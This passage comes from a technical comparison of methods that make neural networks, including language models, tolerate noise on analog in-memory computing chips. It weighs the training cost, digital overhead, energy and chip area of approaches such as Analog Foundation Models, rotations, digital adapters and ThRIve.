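| Analog Foundation Models (Büchel and colleagues) | 90 to 230 hours on 96 GPUs | Nothing beyond an ordinary analog chip | Simulated noise and drift |
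| NORA | No training | Adjustable DAC and separate settings for each column | Simulated, one day after writing |
| Rotations (Karfakis and Gupta) | Short calibration, no training | Less than 1% more operations | Simulated, up to 5 days after writing |
| Digital adapters (Li and colleagues) | Training on a single GPU | About 4% more time per layer | Simulated, up to 10 years after writing |
| ThRIve (Sharma and colleagues) | 28 to 69 minutes on a GPU for small classifiers | SRAM for the adapters | Simulated, 27 to 127 °C |

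Every method in the table that has run on a language model needs either training or extra digital work. The 90 and 230 hours for Analog Foundation Models amount to about 8,600 and 22,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia V100s, an old type of GPU. Büchel and colleagues found that 8 of the newer A100s could do the work of 48 V100s. The GPU-hours needed would still grow with the size of the model, which makes rotations attractive for large models. Rotations also seem to work better on large models.

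The 1% figure for rotations is their share of operations. Their share of energy may be larger, because a digital addition can use more energy than an analog multiplication. Karfakis and Gupta point out that digital work can become the bottleneck on an analog chip. But their method works with one scale and one ADC range per array, which avoids the circuits that separate column settings would need.

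ThRIve's energy-delay product, which is the energy used multiplied by the time taken, depends heavily on the size of its adapters. Sharma and colleagues found that it was up to 5.4 times lower than that of an SRAM-only chip of the same area, partly because the SRAM-only chip has to fetch weights from outside. It was higher than that of the same mixed chip without ThRIve because of the adapters.

For resistive memory, the adapter's rank (the width of its narrow matrices) is one-twelfth of the number of outputs. If the weight matrix W is square, A and B together have a sixth as many numbers as W. By the paper's cell sizes, SRAM takes 75 times as much area per bit as resistive memory, so the adapters' cells would take up about 12 times the area of the cells that hold W. The difference would be smaller for the whole chip because it also includes converters and other circuits. The adapters that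 Li and colleagues used for LLaMA 3.1 8B added only 0.52% more parameters, but they had to handle just one level of noise at a time.

A manufacturer can train a model once to tolerate random noise in general and write the same weights to every chip. Calibration, which corrects the errors of particular cells and amplifiers, requires measurements on each chip at each temperature where those errors change.
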